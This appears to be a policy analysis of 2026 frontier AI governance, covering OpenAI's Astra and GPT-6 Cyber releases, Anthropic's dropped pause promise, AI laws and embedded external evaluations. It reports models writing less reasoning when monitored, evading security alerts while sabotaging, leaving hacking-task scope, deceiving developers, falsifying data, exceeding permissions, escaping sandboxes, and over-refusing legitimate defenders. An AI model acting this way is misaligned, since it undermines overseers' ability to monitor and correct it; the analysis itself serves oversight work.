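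Astra's written reasoning is also less informative than Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what it writes. In one test, models had to follow an instruction about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. According to the UK AI Security Institute's results, Astra can also solve maths problems with a time horizon of about 31 minutes without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read, compared with less than four minutes for Sol.

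Monitoring actions compensates for some of this. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote less, and a monitor that saw only the reasoning caught fewer attacks, but one that also saw the actions caught all of them. The monitor for customers sees both, so it should do well against conspicuous attacks like these. But when OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage a copy of OpenAI's own systems, it sometimes avoided triggering the highest-priority alert, which pages the security team.

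OpenAI's main answer is that Astra should rarely need stopping. Its tests support this up to a point:

| Test without the usual safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by auto-review | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI designed the last test after the Hugging Face incident, using very hard tasks and a tempting shortcut. The UK AI Security Institute simulated a similar situation. Astra faced a difficult hacking challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra went outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs it invented identities to deceive software developers and tried to get malicious code into their projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly,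 Astra went outside the challenge in 2 of 500 runs.

Both results can be accurate, because OpenAI's test covered only two planted services. But Astra's result of zero on one version of the July incident clearly did not carry over to a slightly different version. The institute cautions that Astra often considered whether the situation was simulated, and might behave better if it believed the targets were real. This is only partly reassuring, since Anthropic's models attacked real systems while writing that everything was simulated. The version of Astra available to ordinary customers would probably refuse such a hacking challenge, so the finding matters most for trusted users and for OpenAI's own tests.

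Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same difficulty. In its simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But in about half of all samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way.

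Even a low rate of misaligned behaviour can produce many incidents when there are many users. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour in 34 of 54,218 tasks, or 0.063%. If customers ran ten million tasks a day at that rate, monitors would raise more than 6,000 such flags daily. OpenAI cautions that internal work is not a direct guide to external use, and most of these cases would be far from catastrophic. In one example, Astra used a service's password without asking. Still, the calculation shows why OpenAI wanted a monitor even for its best-aligned model.

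The risk may also increase when agents work for longer. In late September, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and handle a stream of tasks for the same person. In one test, a dot had to work out how its permissions changed from task to task. It exceeded them in a moderately serious way in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations. Still, a monitor that works well for a one-hour coding task may not work as well for an agent that has been running for a month.

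### What Daybreak Blue unlocks

At launch, the public version of Astra could help defenders review and patch code but would refuse to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. A proof of concept is a small working demonstration that someone can exploit a flaw. A few testers got access for advanced security work first, and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme was to follow.

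For users in Daybreak Blue, Astra behaves very differently, as OpenAI's figures for completed tasks show:

| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (authorised practice attacks) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also complete every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. However, Astra under Blue fully completes only 3.5% of a set of more advanced requests, including building chains of exploits and bypassing login systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0% of such requests.

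Access depends on the account, so a stolen Daybreak account is valuable. To get access, users must verify their identity, accept usage restrictions and make legal declarations about their work. From 1 September, individual members also had to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful. OpenAI also restricts access for high-risk organisations and countries. These checks work better against outsiders than against a verified employee who decides to misuse the model.

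Defenders without access work more slowly, which leaves flaws open for attackers to find. Suppose a hospital's security team has a list of 300 possible flaws and time to fix 30 this month. Working exploits would show which flaws are dangerous, but without access the team has to guess or spend days building the exploits by hand. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI cites the technology chief of SpecterOps, a security company, who said GPT-5.6-Cyber finished in less than a day some work that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI also used the model to find, in one operating-system kernel, more than 400 flaws that could give an ordinary user greater control.

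Limited access is probably hardest on small teams, volunteers who maintain free software and researchers in restricted countries. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, which helps those who cannot afford the model, but they must still pass the checks to use it.

Even so, blocking exploits by default seems right for now. An attacker needs only one working exploit for an unpatched system, whereas a defender can often fix a flaw without an exploit. The standard version still helps with review and patching, so defenders without access lose ways to set priorities and test their systems but keep much of the help they need for repairs. This judgement depends on verification being quick and open to small organisations. It also depends on attackers not having an equally capable model from another source, since the block would mostly restrain honest users if they did.

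### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further security training, and rated it Critical. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because it could greatly strengthen cyber attacks if misused. These customers came from the Daybreak Red tier, and OpenAI planned to extend access to the rest of the tier.

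GPT-6 Cyber's abilities justify a cautious release. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them (55%), compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. Mozilla soon began releasing fixes.

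A model built for exploit work cannot refuse most exploit work, so OpenAI has to depend more on choosing its users well and on the model staying within its task. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement describes a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. This is the right property to train, since Astra's worst results in the institute's simulation came when it left the scope of a hacking task.

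Less than two weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical in cyber and High in biology, and Astra also High in AI self-improvement. The safeguards in the new system card include safety training, jailbreak testing and real-time protections, as they did for the first Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) also lists a threat model for AI self-improvement, which the first Astra did not need.

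GPT-6.2 Sol's Critical rating may have the greater practical effect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the model the company's "go-to model for everyday work". Its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, was rated only High eight weeks earlier. In September, OpenAI could reserve its Critical safeguards for one expensive model and offer cheaper models with lighter safeguards. By November, its everyday model was also rated Critical, so false alarms and refusals were likely to affect many more people who had no interest in hacking.

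### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic first offered Mythos under much tighter restrictions. It announced the model in spring 2026, described it as too dangerous to release publicly, and shared it with selected organisations through an initiative called Project Glasswing. A few unauthorised parties still got access. An invitation-only release reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but outsiders could still get access through the staff, contractors or passwords of each admitted organisation.

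On 9 November, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable is available to everyone, with strong safeguards for cyber and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Fable and Mythos differ in much the same way as standard Astra and Astra with Daybreak Blue, though Anthropic gives its two versions separate names. In both cases, the public version is dangerous if its safeguards fail. Someone who found a complete jailbreak for Fable would have much of what Mythos offers without applying for access. Neither design protects against theft of the weights.

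OpenAI trains a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, for its most trusted customers. It can teach that model attack skills that the public model lacks, so a jailbreak of the public model exposes less. This helps less when the public model is already Critical. Extra training can also change a model in unwanted ways, so the developer has to test it again. For instance, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter, less detailed reports. Anthropic avoids this problem by using one model for both the public and trusted customers.

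Who gets the model first also matters. Anthropic gave chosen defenders a period when almost nobody else had the model, so they could use it to fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Everyone else had to wait, including people who wanted the model for work unrelated to security. OpenAI let the public use Astra almost immediately and withheld mainly the exploit work. That approach does more for ordinary users but depends much more on the safeguards working from the first day.

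### The decision to release Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. The first customers got access two days later. OpenAI had been strengthening the safeguards since early August, but outsiders had almost no time to question the company's reasoning before the model was in use.

According to OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group used an internal Safeguards Report in making its recommendation, and the company's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Outside testers supplied evidence but had no vote. OpenAI published a summary of the report, withholding details that might help attackers. The summary includes neither an estimate of the remaining risk nor a limit on acceptable risk, so although readers can follow the argument, they have no standard against which to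 check the conclusion.

The case that the safeguards limit misuse is fairly strong. Standard Astra rarely completes exploit tasks, attackers have to get past several layers, and OpenAI can restrict an account or fix a jailbreak after release. The main reason for doubt is the lack of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which often needed only hours to succeed in earlier tests.

The case is weaker for misaligned action. Astra behaves much better than Sol, but the institute got it to attack outside targets in a simulation. Apollo could not tell how much Astra's awareness of tests affected its behaviour, and monitors can learn less from its reasoning than from Sol's. OpenAI largely argues that a better-aligned model needs less monitoring. That is reasonable if the alignment tests are accurate, but they are harder to trust when the model recognises them, and monitoring is meant to catch what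 they miss.

OpenAI seems to have recognised that its first account was too confident. On 9 September, six days after the release, it revised the system card to say that not observing failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

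## What holds a developer to its framework

OpenAI itself decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough, and it would also have been the first to judge whether it had broken its own rules. Under the Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a suspected violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it confirms one. OpenAI sets no penalty for violations, gives no outside body the power to stop them, and can change the rules.

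### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that OpenAI's filters prevent less harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this, meet the framework's condition on overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to show that they are.

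The requirement to stay more protective is weak, because it depends on how careless the rival is. If the rival's filter stops 10% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the requirement with one that stops 11%. The condition about overall risk is stricter, because OpenAI would have to show that the rival's model was about as capable and that attackers could easily switch to it. But if several developers adopted clauses like this one, the least careful of them would still lower the standard for the rest.

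Having to announce the adjustment is probably the best protection, since the company would have to defend it in public. However, OpenAI can take rivals into account without an announcement, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless release by another company could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without anyone calling this an adjustment.

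The clause is probably harder to use for training-time safeguards, because OpenAI could rarely confirm how a rival isolates its RL runs, while anyone can test whether a rival's public model refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it announced that Astra was safe enough to release.

### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would change the Preparedness Framework to bring its monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment, but it gave no date for the change. According to Constantin, the company thought the framework no longer suited the systems it was building. Axios reported that the rewrite was already under way and that most of the document dated from 2023.

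Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and approved its release under Version 2, which it had expected to update before any model reached Critical. By early December, OpenAI had released four models that it rated Critical, but it does not appear to have published a new version, so Version 2 still applies.

Most of what OpenAI has added since August is stricter than version 2, which makes rewriting a rule just as it begins to apply look less suspicious. A company that finds its safeguards too weak should be able to strengthen them without waiting for a new edition. The problem is the long interval before that edition appears, when outsiders can hold OpenAI only to a framework it considers out of date.

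Outsiders also cannot assume that the next version will keep everything in this one. In version 2, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers, saying it did not meet the definition of severe harm, and moved it to other policies. OpenAI could also remove the instruction to halt development at Critical, perhaps for good reasons, and the public might learn of this only when the new version appeared.

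### The dispute over Anthropic's pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It has since removed that promise. Williams and Freund note that the promise always had an escape clause. The policy's first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

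Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. Other reasons came from trying to apply the policy. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before such studies could finish.

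The higher safety levels might also have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave a company a strong incentive to find that its model had not crossed a threshold, since declaring that it had could lead to a pause.

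Critics reply that the promise was useful because deploying a model without the promised safeguards would have embarrassed Anthropic and brought public criticism and perhaps action by regulators. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to others, whereas a report in which a developer admits high risk and then justifies deployment is much easier to ignore. Some people also felt misled because Anthropic had not corrected the widespread belief that the commitment was firm.

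The two sides disagree most about the timing. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the levels it could not meet alone. But two weeks before the change, it had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research. The new policy dropped that threshold, along with the requirement attached to it, and kept only a much higher one.

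Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to support the change on balance. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly. Using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They prefer openness, and they value the new Risk Reports because these also cover some internal models.

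This is a good argument about what Anthropic should have done in February 2026, but a poor defence of the original promise. It was obvious in 2023 that competitors might not pause, and that is when a promise to pause would be hard to keep. If a company would drop the promise in that situation, others should not have relied on it. The critics are also right that Anthropic could have replaced the promise with other firm commitments. Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending on its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

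Some procedural checks remain. Each year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The reviewer can check whether Anthropic published a Risk Report on time, for example, but not whether the policy should have required a pause. Staff can report violations anonymously. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are clearly better and cost about the same.

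### What the law requires at each stage

Laws can make it harder to abandon a safeguard, though the main ones leave the choice of safeguards largely to developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

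The EU AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this category. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

| When the duty applies | California | New York, from 2027 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and during training | Publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover the security of unreleased weights | Much the same as California | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computation threshold; run lighter tests at chosen points; continue development only if the risk is acceptable |
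| Internal use | Explain in the framework how the company manages the risk; send the state summaries of its assessments, normally every three months | Much the same as California | Continued assessment of covered models; unsettled for models that never reach the market |
| Release | Publish a report with the results of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Much the same as California | Complete a full risk assessment and give the EU's AI Office a detailed report |
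| After a serious incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Report within 72 hours | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's most important requirement is that large developers follow the frameworks they publish, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The Midas Project relied on this requirement in its February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

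However, the developer writes the framework, so a company that promises less has less to comply with. It can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A company could therefore weaken a rule just as it starts to apply and explain the change afterward. California's ban on materially false or misleading statements is harder to avoid because it covers whatever a company says about catastrophic risk, wherever it says it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

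Only the EU has a rule on whether training may continue. Under the Code, a developer may continue developing a model only if it has found the model's systemic risk acceptable. This is similar to OpenAI's rule for Critical models but applies at every capability level. The developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must give them to the AI Office, which can question them. The EU rule is therefore the strongest of the three for training, though it may not cover a model that never leaves the company.

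The Hugging Face incident shows how uncertain the reporting duties are for accidents during testing. Most of California's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI designed its tests to elicit exploits, not secret messages between agents, so the exclusion probably would not apply. But lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI or only evaded its controls.

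### How OpenAI translated its policy into law

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. OpenAI designates it as its official framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The document does not mention New York.

The new document covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, which is far below the older Preparedness Framework's level for severe harm. Its top cyber tier copies the wording of the older framework's Critical threshold almost exactly, and the tier below closely resembles the High threshold.

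However, the legal document does not include the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development at Critical. OpenAI promises not to *deploy* the model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high. It may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable, but it does not promise to stop development otherwise.

California's duty applies to the framework a company publishes under the law, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the place for practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI might therefore be able to break its best-known promise, the rule on halting development, without breaking the law. California's attorney general could argue in reply that OpenAI's legal document refers to the Preparedness Framework for how the company makes decisions and presents the two as a joint account of its practices. A false claim to have followed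 the halting rule could also count as misleading. Still, keeping the two documents separate makes the rule harder to enforce. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so the same question arises for its Responsible Scaling Policy.

OpenAI's coverage of internal models is also narrow. The legal document covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get around oversight. OpenAI says only that risk assessment *may* take place during development. The EU Code suggests scheduling lighter tests by training computation or stage of development, but OpenAI's examples of when to test are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that the risk has changed. Under that approach, a long RL run might not trigger a test until someone already suspected that it had changed the risk.

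OpenAI is more specific about security. It lists encryption for unreleased weights, approval by more than one person, and sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. But it published this list during the period when agents in its RL runs were finding ways to reach the internet. The list may have accurately described how OpenAI had set up the sandboxes, but the agents still got out. A regulator can learn from such a document which controls a company has chosen, but needs other evidence to know whether they work.

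OpenAI makes this document harder to change quietly than the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI will review the document at least once a year, present material changes to a board committee and its Irish subsidiary's board, and publish the reasons for those changes within 30 days. If it finds that it has not followed its EU commitments, it must write a plan to correct this.

### Federal action in the United States

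The US government has concentrated on release. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

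Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. This seems right from a developer's point of view, since a request is hard to refuse when the government has just taken a competitor's models off the market. However, a licensing law would normally include published criteria and a way to appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so developers and the public know little about how models are tested.

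These powers would have done little about the summer's accidents. Thirty days before release, a model has usually finished most of its training, and the company may have been using it internally for months. The government would not see a research model that its developer never plans to release. Withdrawing a product does not stop staff from using the same model to build its successor.

Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would apply earlier. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after the first Astra, so the wait could be as long as the interval between two major releases.

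None of this is law. But the proposal would address Anthropic's reason for abandoning its pause, because the same rule would bind its American competitors. Williams and Freund had argued that Anthropic's own logic required it to push harder for regulation, and this proposal partly satisfies that requirement.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic can afford expensive assessments more easily than a smaller rival can, though rules limited to frontier developers would spare most small companies. A more practical difficulty is that officials would have to judge a partly trained model using tests that its own developer finds hard to interpret. When deciding whether to block training, they would probably need to consider the state of the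 sandbox and monitoring as well as capability scores.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls on governments to set common transparency rules and strengthen public institutions for testing models before deployment. On slowing development, it supports combining joint action by developers with government incentives, but leaves concrete proposals for later.

### What outsiders can check

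METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows what an outside reviewer can add. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

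The agreement that risk is low is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends on the model's limited capability, and Anthropic is working to make its next model more capable. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, METR also came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have overestimated this training-time safeguard.

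Outsiders can examine deployment safeguards more easily than training safeguards. Once a model is public, anyone with an account can try to jailbreak it, and the UK AI Security Institute has repeatedly succeeded. But outsiders cannot test a sandbox they have no access to, or tell from a finished model whether anyone monitored its training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. It also notes that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to an alert.

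In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI announced the first agreements, with four organisations, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company. They will study whether training rewards models for subverting oversight, whether models try this in tests or internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring data. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and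 debug training runs.

This is much better access than outsiders had in July. METR may find bad behaviour that OpenAI's own monitors missed, which a safety case for training needs as evidence. But METR will look at one training run, and the July attack came from a test. Finding no bad behaviour in the largest run would not show that OpenAI was watching its smaller experiments.

The evaluators also have less freedom than employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticises the fact that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. When approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that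 no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The restriction on conversations matters because logs contain only what someone chose to log. An engineer might mention that a team had switched off a monitor to meet a deadline, or that an "isolated" cluster shared a service with another one. Evaluators would have trouble finding either fact in the records they requested unless they already suspected it.

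The evaluators also face limits on what they can publish. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then at least know that evidence was missing, whereas Anthropic's public risk report did not disclose this about its monitoring. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's original promise.

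Evaluators working under these terms can check particular claims, such as whether a monitor flagged certain behaviour in a given run, but claims about everything the company does are much harder to check. To confirm that OpenAI monitors *all* frontier inference, they would need a list of its computing jobs and some assurance that the list was complete. A pause is also hard to confirm. OpenAI's chips stayed busy with other work while it held back its large RL run in August, so an outsider could not have verified the pause from the company's power use or spending.

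Auditors may eventually take on some of this work. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) treats it as a continuation of self-regulation, built around independent audits and internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing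 their work.
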